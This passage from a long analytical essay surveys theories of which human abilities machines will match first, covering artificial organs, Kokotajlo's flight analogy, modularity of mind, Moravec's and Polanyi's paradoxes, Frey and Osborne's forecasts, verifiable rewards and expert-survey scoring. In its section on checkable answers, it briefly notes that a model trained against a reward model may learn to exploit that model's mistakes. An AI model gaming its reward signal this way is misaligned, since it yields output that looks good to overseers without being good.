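Medical usefulness also limits which artificial organs get developed. According to the document, for many organs a device 100 times less efficient than the original would be useless to a patient, so hardly anyone invests in one.

Both filters are weaker for the brain than for the liver. In a survey of artificial organs in Communications of the ACM, Samuel Greengard attributes slow progress over the last half-century partly to bodily processes that scientists still do not fully understand. But he also describes problems that come from working inside a body. An implant must not provoke harmful reactions and must respond to the body's changing needs, and a heart pump needs a lot of power for months or years without interruption. A program that takes over a translator's work does not have to operate inside the translator's body.

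Machine learning also makes reproducing a function less dependent on understanding it. Someone has to design an artificial liver function by function. Language models, however, learned to write persuasive letters from the vast record of human writing, even though nobody has ever characterised how people do it. Plenty of human abilities, such as calming a frightened child or noticing that a colleague is about to resign, have left no such record and are also hard to test. Like the table of organs, a list of the faculties that machines have matched is therefore biased towards those that someone could define well enough to measure.

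### Is there any reason to expect a constant gap?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion thread that Yudkowsky started, one commenter called the argument from a constant gap crazy and explained what would make it more convincing. The comparison covered few artefacts, and its estimates were very rough. The commenter could not work out how to choose measures in the same spirit, so could not have repeated the comparison on new cases. It was unclear why the gap should apply to the size of a brain when it could equally apply to the computation needed to train a brain. No one had checked whether the gap was just as constant in 2000 or 1950, or explained what would keep it constant.

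The solar rows support the complaint about measures. Solar panels are ten times better than plants at converting sunlight, but take 10,000 times as long to recover the energy used to make them. The second figure compares the fastest-growing water plants, which double in about half a day, with panels that cost $1 per watt. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour and five hours of strong sun a day, a panel takes about 4,000 days to earn back its price. Studies that add up the energy used to make panels usually find that they recover it in a year or two, which would reduce the gap to about three orders of magnitude. Someone could therefore choose measures that give a typical gap of 2 to 3, or measures that give a different one.

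The document's historical notes allow a rough check of whether the gap is constant over time, and they suggest it is not. The price of solar panels fell by about two orders of magnitude from the 1960s to the late 2010s. The price of digital cameras with the same performance fell by about four orders of magnitude from 1991. Leaves and eyes did not change noticeably in either period. So if the gap between solar panels and leaves equaled the gap between cameras and eyes at the end, the two gaps cannot have been equal in 1991.

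The commenter did sketch a theory that could support a constant gap. Evolution and human engineering both search through a vast number of possible designs. If both are still far from the best design, the quality of their results may depend mainly on how much of that space they have searched, and only slightly on the problem. The gap would then reflect how much more searching evolution has done, and would be similar wherever both were optimizing for the same thing.

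This idea is reasonable, but it requires conditions that often fail. An ordinary solar panel already captures about a fifth of the energy in sunlight, so it cannot be far from the limit. Engineers also search harder in some areas than in others. Companies have spent far more on improving computer chips than dialysis machines, so on this theory the gap for chips should have shrunk faster.

A tenfold error in the estimate of the computation needed for training would shift Cotra's forecast by only about two and a half years, as long as the trends she assumed continue. She assumed that the cost of computation would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that from 2025 spending on the largest projects would double every two years. Together, these trends increase the computation available, relative to the amount required,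 tenfold in about two and a half years. They do not help predict the order in which machines will match human faculties, because the comparison with the brain does not divide it into faculties.

### Birds and planes

The rest of the body may also be a poor guide because evolution is subject to constraints that engineers can ignore. Kokotajlo (2021) used this point in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* to dispute a common argument that advanced AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient.

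Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s making the same case about flight. Birds flap their wings, sense tiny eddies in the air and soar for hours without effort, and nobody knew how they did it. All of this was true, but aeroplanes arrived soon afterwards, and they neither flapped nor came close to birds' energy efficiency. Kokotajlo suspected that what mattered was the ratio of an engine's power to its weight, and he found that the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was close to bird muscle by that measure. A research assistant then collected figures for other engines, which showed that the ratio improved over time and reached that of bird muscle at about the time people first flew. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

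He thinks that the size of a neural network and the length of its training could play the same part in AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI.
2. Evolution could not have used that design. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give an animal many more chances to die before it reproduced.
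3. Evolution would therefore have produced a compact brain full of specialised tricks, which is what people have.
4. So the brain would look just as it does whether or not the simple design works, and its complexity is almost no evidence either way.

Step 4 follows from the first three steps, which are hard to fault within their limits. Although the argument doesn't establish that the simple design works, it gives sceptics a harder task. They must name a property of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that engineers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power.

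Kokotajlo considered whether an AI could do without the ability to learn from little data. A sceptic could argue that an AI needs this ability to run a company, because the world would change before a slow learner had enough experience, and that decades of research had failed to produce it. Kokotajlo thought this argument had a good form but was not persuaded by it. Since then, developers have trained leading language models on more than ten trillion words of text, while a child hears well under a billion words before adulthood. The models still learn very inefficiently by human standards, but they do a great deal of useful work. This supports Kokotajlo's view for tasks with plenty of written examples, but the question remains open for tasks without them.

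Aeroplanes also show that a machine can succeed at only some of what an animal does. They carry more than any bird and fly faster, but they cannot land on a twig or catch an insect in the air. The smallest drone in the comparison of artefacts is 40 millimetres across, while the smallest flying insect measures about 0.15 millimetres. Someone who knew in 1895 that engines would soon match bird muscle could have predicted flying machines, but would have needed other information to predict which of a bird's abilities those machines would have.

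Flight is only one case, and it is famous because it worked. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and asks for a proper study of other problems where nature offered an obvious model. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had already planned one in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). It listed 32 candidate problems, including hovering, adhesion, pumping blood and liver function. For each, it meant to collect the best performance by evolution and by engineers, tracking the engineers' results over time. It would then measure how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's performance to equalling and then doubling it, and how much their first equally good design resembled the natural one. This would have addressed several of the objections to a constant gap. AI Impacts still lists the project as in progress and without results, although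 it has published figures on the energy efficiency of flight, which Kokotajlo cites.

### Are mental faculties like organs?

The comparisons above treat the brain as a single organ. Replacing human faculties one at a time would be easier if the mind were like a body, with separate parts for separate jobs. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that the mind is something like this. He described the language faculty as a "mental organ" that grows in a child much as an arm does. In his view, experience triggers and shapes this growth but does not supply the plan. His main evidence was that children acquire the grammar of their language from limited examples and with little correction.

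In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor described what a separable faculty would be like. A module, in his sense, handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and can break down while the rest of the mind keeps working. Its most important property is that it is "informationally encapsulated", which means that it cannot use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them, because the part of the mind that judges length by eye cannot use that knowledge.

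An encapsulated faculty would be the best candidate for replacement, because an engineer could build a substitute knowing only its inputs and required outputs. Similarly, the designer of a heart pump can ignore most of what the liver does.

But Fodor thought only the outer parts of the mind were modular, chiefly the senses and the first stages of understanding speech. He doubted that central reasoning, which settles what a person believes and decides to do, could be divided into modules. Anything a person knows may bear on any question, and even botany could bear on astronomy if someone found the connection. How well a belief is supported also depends on how it fits with everything else the person believes. A reasoning module sealed off from the rest of the mind could not draw on all of that knowledge or check that fit. Fodor thought psychology and AI had got almost nowhere with central reasoning,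 and he was not optimistic about future progress.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, was more hopeful. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he described the whole mind as a system of organs of computation, which natural selection had shaped to solve the problems our foraging ancestors faced, including reasoning about tools, animals and other people. Fodor replied in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). The dispute was partly about words, since Pinker's modules are specialised for a job but need not be isolated from one another. That distinction matters for replacement, because a faculty that constantly draws on others is hard to replace separately, however specialised it is.

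Brain damage provides some of the best evidence that mental faculties can be separated. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severely impaired grammar after strokes or other brain injuries. The men could not reliably tell who was chasing whom in a simple sentence, but they could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. Grammar and calculation must therefore be at least partly separate in adults. This is weaker evidence about machines, because the men had acquired both abilities before losing one, which leaves open whether anyone could build one without the other.

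The history of AI fits Fodor's division fairly well for perception. Engineers built useful programs that only recognised faces or only transcribed speech. But fully understanding language takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", grammar does not settle what "it" refers to, so a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. The programs that eventually handled such sentences well were language models, which had learned grammar and a vast number of facts in the same training, so they did not replace the language faculty alone.

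Language models are also evidence against Fodor's doubt about central reasoning. They often use remote but relevant facts to answer a question, although they miss some obvious ones. Nobody can yet explain in much detail how they find the relevant facts, so Fodor was closer to the truth about how hard such reasoning is to understand than about whether a machine could do any of it.

As with calculators in shops and offices, a machine can take over a job without matching the whole human faculty. This often depends on whether people can divide up the work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables so that most of his workers only had to add and subtract. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the following decades, took this as a model. Esposito describes how Babbage toured workshops and factories to study how manufacturers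 organised labour, and how a single machine could then take over a sequence of simple operations that had once needed many workers. Mathematicians still had to choose the formulas for de Prony's tables, and nobody found a way to reduce that job to additions.

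## Which features of a task have predicted when machines would master it?

De Prony's tables suggest another way to predict automation, which is to look for a feature of the task itself that makes it easy for machines. People have proposed at least four such features. Each implies an order in which machines should master tasks, and enough time has passed to check much of each order.

### Moravec's paradox

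The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that natural selection had been improving the parts of the brain that handle sight and movement for up to a billion years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People's brains are so good at seeing and walking that both feel easier than algebra, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

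The age of a skill cannot fully explain how hard it is for machines. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He expects machines to struggle only with old skills that also strongly affected whether an animal survived and reproduced. He also argues that the human genome can't contain a trained brain, only a design and a way of learning, because it holds less than a gigabyte of information, while recording the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100,000 gigabytes. Erdil thinks these evolved ways of learning to see and move are still better than anything engineers have.

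How much selection a skill has undergone is hard to measure, so Erdil suggests using the gap between average people and the best, after equal training. Nearly everyone walks about equally well, but the best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones. Skills with large gaps should be automated first, so he expected machines to take over much of mathematics, science, software engineering, digital art and management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Progress in mathematics and programming has fit his prediction so far. However, he was writing a week after OpenAI announced a model with large gains in both, so those were fairly safe predictions.

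The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that its examples are selected. Tasks can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, which gives four combinations:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing football |
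| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices |

AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, because they are boring, or tasks that are hard for both, because nobody is making progress on them. As a hypothetical example of how much this could matter, suppose there are 100 tasks of each of the four kinds, so that difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. If researchers discuss only 10 of the tasks that are easy for both, 10 of those that are hard for both, and all of the rest, then among the tasks they discuss, 91% of those that are hard for people will be easy for machines, compared with only 9% of those that are easy for people.

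This objection shows that a list of examples is weak evidence, but not that the paradox is false for some set of tasks fixed in advance, such as paid work. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, comes closest to testing that systematically. He had three language models rate about 19,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations on four features: how much people vary in performance, how much data exists, how much the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, science and engineering came out most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction least. The results correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of how much time GPT-4 could save workers. But that index also consists of judgements, some of them GPT-4's own, so the agreement isn't evidence that machines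 will master the tasks in that order.

Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision, which people used to cite as an example of the paradox. It improved abruptly around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips, although most of the ideas were older than Moravec's book. Vision is an ancient skill, yet programs matched people on a standard test of labelling photographs by 2015, ten years before any AI system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

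The programs that solved algebra problems in the 1960s, which Moravec could cite in his defence, worked only on narrow, fully specified problems. So did the early planning programs he had in mind when he called reasoning easy. His forecast has been accurate for handling objects but not for recognising them, and its accuracy for reasoning depends on which kinds of reasoning one counts.

### Tasks that people can write rules for

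In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face, but hardly anyone could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd. The economist David Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox and treated it as the main obstacle to automation, because programmers cannot write rules for a task if nobody can explain how they do it.

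Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had already built an economic model on this idea in 2003. They called a task routine if it follows explicit rules, as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly do. They expected computers to replace people at routine tasks and to help them with non-routine mental work, such as legal writing and medical diagnosis. Non-routine manual work, such as cleaning and truck driving, would change little. In their model, the economy's output is

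*Q* = (*L*ᵣ + *C*)^(1−β) × *L*ₙ^β

where *L*ᵣ is routine labour, *C* is computing, *L*ₙ is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Adding *C* to *L*ᵣ means that a unit of computing does exactly the same job as a unit of routine labour, so routine workers cannot earn more than the equivalent computing costs. As computing gets cheaper, their wages fall, firms buy more of it, and non-routine workers become more productive. If β is one half, for example, quadrupling the routine input doubles what an extra non-routine worker adds.

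The model fitted the late twentieth century well. Autor and his colleagues found that, between 1960 and 1998, the American industries that adopted computers fastest also shifted fastest from routine to non-routine tasks.

Machine learning weakened the rule, because a programmer can now train a program on many labelled photographs to recognise cats, without describing a cat. Machines now also recognise faces, drive cars and write persuasive paragraphs, which are all standard examples of tasks that rely on tacit knowledge. Language models draft legal documents and suggest diagnoses, both of which were on the 2003 list of non-routine work.

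Tacit knowledge may still protect workers where it leaves no record for machines to learn from. Schaal cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found in 2025 that employment of early-career workers in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to others. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. They suggest experienced workers are safer because they have learned things on the job that nobody has written down. That is plausible, but firms that want fewer staff often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which would produce a similar pattern.

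### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

By 2013, machine learning was good enough that the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne no longer treated non-routine work as safe from automation. In *The Future of Employment*, they named three obstacles they expected to remain once computers could learn from large amounts of data: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

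Their method had three steps:

1. They and a group of machine-learning researchers went through 70 occupations and labelled each as either fully automatable or not, using descriptions of its tasks.
2. They described every occupation by nine ratings from the government catalogue, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion, and caring for others.
3. They trained a statistical classifier to predict the 70 labels from the nine ratings, then applied it to 702 occupations to get a probability of automation for each.

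In "The Future of Employment", Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Their classifier did fairly well at predicting labels it had not seen. But the labels were researchers' opinions, so this tested only whether the ratings could reproduce those opinions, not whether the opinions were right.

Frey and Osborne ranked occupations by how easily machines could do them, and the order now looks wrong in many places. They gave writers a 3.8% chance of automation, software developers 4.2% and graphic designers 8.2%, but restaurant cooks 96%, roofers 90% and dishwashers 77%. Language models and image generators can do much of the work in the first group, while robots do very little of the work in the second, so the ranking has these two groups in the wrong order. In Schaal's index, graphic designers are among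 the five most exposed occupations, and his scores are negatively related to Frey and Osborne's. This doesn't mean that writers have lost their jobs or will, and the two decades covered by the forecast are not over.

They did recognise that manipulation was hard for machines, but their figure for roofers probably reflects the fact that the government's ratings compare occupations with one another. A surgeon gets a high score for needing exceptional dexterity, while a dishwasher gets a low one because the job needs only the dexterity that almost every adult has. If Moravec was right about hands, that ordinary dexterity is what is hard for machines, and ratings of this kind will not reflect the difficulty.

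Frey and Osborne returned to the subject ten years later in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that language models had weakened the social bottleneck for on-screen interactions, but argued that face-to-face relationships would keep their value. They thought AI could now produce a lot of creative work by recombining what it had learned, but doubted that it could make real breakthroughs. Perception and manipulation remained a bottleneck outside controlled settings. Their criterion now depended less on a job's mental demands and more on whether someone had to be there in person. This fits language models much better, though it was easier to get right after seeing the models.

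### Data, practice and answers that a computer can check

Machines might also first master the tasks that are easiest to train them on. The successes at Go and protein folding suggested that it helps to have many examples, practice that takes few resources, and answers that a computer can check.

Checkable answers matter because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose a language model writes 16 solutions to a problem whose answer is 42, and four of them end in 42. A simple program gives those four a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then changes the network's adjustable numbers in the direction

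Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(solution *i*)

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for solution *i*, *r̄* is the average reward, and ∇ log *p* is the direction that makes that solution more probable. Each correct solution has a weight of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has a weight of −0.25 and becomes less likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model increasingly works in ways that tend to produce right answers. No person has to write a solution or read an attempt.

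The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that training of this kind raised one model's score on an American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. But if all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model must therefore already succeed sometimes, and it usually gets that initial ability from examples.

A program cannot practice legal argument this way. As Narayanan writes in AI as Normal Technology, it cannot write millions of arguments and find out at once which are good. Developers can train a second model to imitate human judges and use its scores as rewards, but the first model may then learn to exploit the second one's mistakes. Narayanan suggests that the lack of reliable checks, along with gaps in what anyone knows, could be what limits AI reasoning. For example, a model cannot use medical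 journals to work out the result of a trial that nobody has run.

The supply of examples, the availability of automatic checks, and the ease of practice explain much of the recent pattern of progress. Programming has plentiful examples, and a computer can run the tests. Translation has no automatic check but has an enormous supply of examples. Household robots have few recorded examples to learn from, and practicing is slow and breaks things.

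But the conditions are not sufficient. Share prices are extremely hard to predict, despite decades of data and automatic checks every second, because they already reflect most of what traders know. The conditions also don't explain some failures. In 2024, leading language models often miscounted the letters in common words, although anyone could generate unlimited practice questions and check the answers instantly. The models received text in chunks of several letters, so their input didn't show the spelling directly.

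One good test of this rule against later progress is a list of criteria for tasks that suit machine learning, which Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017. The criteria about training, large digital datasets and clear feedback, have held up very well. Those about what neural networks could not do have held up less well. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought suitable tasks would not require detailed explanations of decisions or long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge. Language models now do a lot of both, although their explanations do not always match how they reached the answer.

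### What AI researchers expected

Researchers have also forecast when AI would master particular tasks, so anyone can compare the order they expected with what happened. In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences to estimate when AI would reach each of 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

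In February 2023, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached ten of the 32. He counted only publicly disclosed achievements and describes his verdicts as somewhat subjective. Some of the results are below, with the year in which the researchers expected an even chance of success.

| Milestone | Expected | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | No |
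| Beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft 2 | 2022 | No |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Yes |
| Write simple, readable Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | Yes |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | No |
| Write a school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | No |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | No |
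| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | No |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | No |

Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When he shuffled their forecast dates at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest. But he tried only one shuffle, and another might have given a noticeably different result.

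A simpler way to check the order is to pair each of the ten milestones reached with each of the 22 not reached, which makes 220 pairs. Based on the median dates in Levermore's table, the researchers expected the reached milestone to come first in 105 pairs and second in 57, and gave both the same date in the other 58. If ties count as half right, their score is 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Disputed verdicts don't change this much. For example, Levermore marked the school essay as not reached three months after ChatGPT appeared, and many teachers would have disagreed. Changing that verdict raises the score to 63%.

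Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and slower than expected at games and robotics. When a machine first does a task depends on effort as well as difficulty. Progress in games may have been slow partly because laboratories that could have beaten the best StarCraft players lost interest and worked on other things. Similarly, Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on.

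The largest error concerns mathematics. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before they succeeded at the Putnam competition. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. Solutions to that paper were already public, so the model might have seen some of them. But a month later the start-up Axiom reported computer-checked proofs for all twelve problems on the new paper, although some took longer than the time allowed. Both companies were reporting on their own systems, but together the results make it likely that machines reached this milestone about 25 years early.

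Robots were slower to master laundry folding than experts had predicted. In 2025 the robotics company Dyna reported that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, and napkins are much easier to fold than shirts. Someone who relied on Moravec's paradox instead of the experts would have correctly predicted that machines would master mathematics before laundry folding. So would someone who asked which task was easier for machines to practice and for a computer to check.

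Running did not fit the paradox. In April 2026, the Associated Press reported that a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor had finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. Running is an ancient skill that surely helped our ancestors survive, yet a machine reached this level about two years ahead of the forecast. A robot can practise running in simulation, where a program can easily measure speed and falls, whereas cloth and fingers are much harder to simulate accurately.

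Researchers' forecasts of these dates changed substantially in later surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the year between those surveys, which included the release of ChatGPT, 21 of 32 forecasts moved earlier. Yet of 18 tasks that they compared with 2016, 15 had forecasts that moved later. They kept every task from 2016, even any that AI had already mastered. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that respondents in 2022 still put at least one such task years in the future.

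Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, people asked to name the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task chose dates about 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the next survey, describes an even larger gap. Researchers questioned in December 2024 expected machines to be better and cheaper at every task by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Differences of a few years between milestones in these surveys therefore deserve little weight.

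### Robots in factories and homes

Factories worldwide were operating about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and had installed 542,000 that year. Most succeed because engineers have removed the variation from their work. A conveyor brings every car door to the same spot, so the welding robot doesn't have to locate it. Autor described this in 2014 as one of two ways around Polanyi's paradox, the other being machine learning. Removing variation makes a non-routine task routine, and it requires control of the surroundings.

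Robot makers don't have that control over other people's kitchens. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot priced at $20,000. For chores that NEO could not do alone, 1X planned to have an employee operate it remotely, through its cameras. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot before the launch, a person was controlling everything it did. In January 2026, Narayanan said people were still wondering whether they would ever get robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers.

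Automation has gone further in driving. According to AI as Normal Technology, Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years before driverless cars and trucks became a familiar political issue, and the cars are already much safer than human drivers. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and it doesn't need to touch anything. Most of the difficulty of driving is in perception and prediction, and companies could collect data for both by driving around.

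Robotics companies are now trying to collect similar data for hands. When a remote operator does a chore through a robot, the camera images and movements are recorded as an example. This data could help test the training-conditions rule against the evolutionary explanation. If household robots mainly lack examples, they should improve quickly as the recordings accumulate, much as computer vision did after 2012. If Erdil is right that evolution has given people much better ways of learning to move, robots may need far more examples than any company can afford to record.

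## Can intelligence be ranked on a single scale?

Moravec, Frey and Osborne tried to rank tasks. Many people instead rank machines, on the same scale of intelligence as animals and humans. If such a scale exists, a program that beats the world chess champion may seem to have moved up it, and so to have come closer to human ability at everything else.

### The linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the view that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale the linear model of intelligence. Their short summary of the paper (2026) illustrates the model by ranking, from least to most intelligent, nematodes (tiny worms), frogs, cats, apes and humans. Specialised AI systems rank below people, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at about the human level, and superintelligence is above it. The model covers how minds rank, not how fast anyone builds them, but a forecast that machine intelligence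 will grow exponentially also needs the scale, because without it there is no quantity to grow.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as engineers combined more methods, until it was as flexible as people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put the best AI of the time far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He described a machine that would later equal one person, then all of humanity combined, and then far exceed that.

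But Bostrom did not think a narrow success moved a machine up the scale. He pointed out that bats interpret sonar better than people, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs are better at chess. In his view, the profound issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for humans in all areas. Kurzweil's account gives slightly more support to the view that a chess victory is progress towards human-level AI, because he expected general systems to grow out of narrow ones. But the narrow systems would have to become broader, and chess programs never did.

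### The case against a single scale

Building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such scale exists. Their argument has five steps:

1. The human standard shifts. People regarded mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then decided that it was not enough.
2. The standard is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. Someone could list every type of task, give each a weight and calculate a total, but an equally plausible list would give a very different total.
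3. It is hard to justify using humans as the standard at all. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they can't spell. People learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic and can hold very little in mind at once.
4. These problems would matter less if a single measurable capacity lay behind performance in most domains. But there may be no such capacity. Seeing objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligence, and it may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles.
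5. General intelligence is therefore best understood as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. There are too many goals and environments to reduce to one number without making arbitrary choices.

Events in early 2026 support the first two steps. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Less than two weeks later, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew attention to an article by the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues arguing that language models had already reached that level. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead DeepMind's Gemini models, said in May that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees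 humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He now thinks they cannot yet learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

Besides disagreeing about weights, people disagree about whether acting intelligently is enough to be intelligent. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Patrick Lin objected that Chen and his colleagues seemed to rely on behaviourism, roughly the view that it is enough. People who disagree about behaviourism could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a machine has human-level intelligence.

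The argument about weights is weaker than it looks, because different weights do not always produce different rankings. Suppose that many systems take two tests, and that the scores vary equally on both. One researcher gives 80% of the weight to the first test and 20% to the second, while another does the reverse. If the two tests correlate at *r*, the researchers' totals correlate at

(0.32 + 0.68*r*) ÷ (0.68 + 0.32*r*)

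When *r* is zero, this comes to 0.47, so the two researchers will often disagree about which system is better. When *r* is 0.9, it comes to 0.96, and they will nearly always agree. The weights are equally arbitrary in both cases, but when *r* is 0.9 they hardly affect the ranking.

Whether intelligence can be ranked on a single scale therefore depends on how strongly abilities correlate, which has to be measured. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, since they say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. As evidence of weak correlations, they rely on differences between species and on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several separate intelligences. Gardner's theory is poor evidence, because people's scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. Differences between species are better evidence,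 but they may not apply to language models, which, unlike animals, are trained on a large part of everything people have written.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Schneider calls a system a "savant" if it has at least one superhuman ability and falls well short of ordinary people in others. She includes chatbots, which have been trained on far more text than anyone could read but have had trouble with tasks as basic as counting. They are much broader than a chess program, so they do not fit the usual idea of narrow AI. They are not AGI either, if AGI means behaving just like a normal human on ordinary mental tasks. Developers would have to remove some of the chatbots' abilities, as well as fix their weaknesses, to make them meet that definition.

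Schneider warns that anyone who expects a humanlike machine to arrive before a superhuman one could therefore be caught off guard. This warning holds even if intelligence does have a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the scale to a mountain: every climber who reaches the top must pass the three-quarter mark, but they need not all take the same path. A machine could pass the human level with a mixture of abilities that no human has. (They go further and deny that the mountain has a definite top.)

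They prefer the term "strange intelligence", partly because many autistic people object to how others have used the word "savant". Schwitzgebel credited the idea to Chilson in a 2023 blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*. A mind is stranger the less it resembles ours. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus, unlike an AI system, has to find food and a mate. A system can also give the same answers as a person and still be strange because it reaches them differently.

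Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a neural network that had labelled it correctly now gets it badly wrong. Some critics concluded that such networks never learned what the objects were. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation, that the networks use patterns that help to identify the objects but that people cannot see. They altered images so that a network would mistake a dog for a cat, for example, and labelled them with the network's wrong answers. They then trained a new network on only these images, all of which looked mislabelled to a person. The new network could still classify unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs.

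Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a conclusion for each side of the debate about AI. Sceptics cannot show that a system lacks broad ability by pointing to one foolish error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this proves that they are unintelligent. Enthusiasts, for their part, cannot establish broad ability with a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test. (Language models already score above the human average on some of these.)

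Both conclusions are right about a single result, but many results together can be stronger evidence. If a system failed at a hundred ordinary tasks of very different kinds, it would be hard to dismiss all those failures as blind spots. People could also use the idea of strange intelligence to excuse any failure, unless someone says beforehand which tasks a broadly able system should manage.

### Could a machine still be better at everything?

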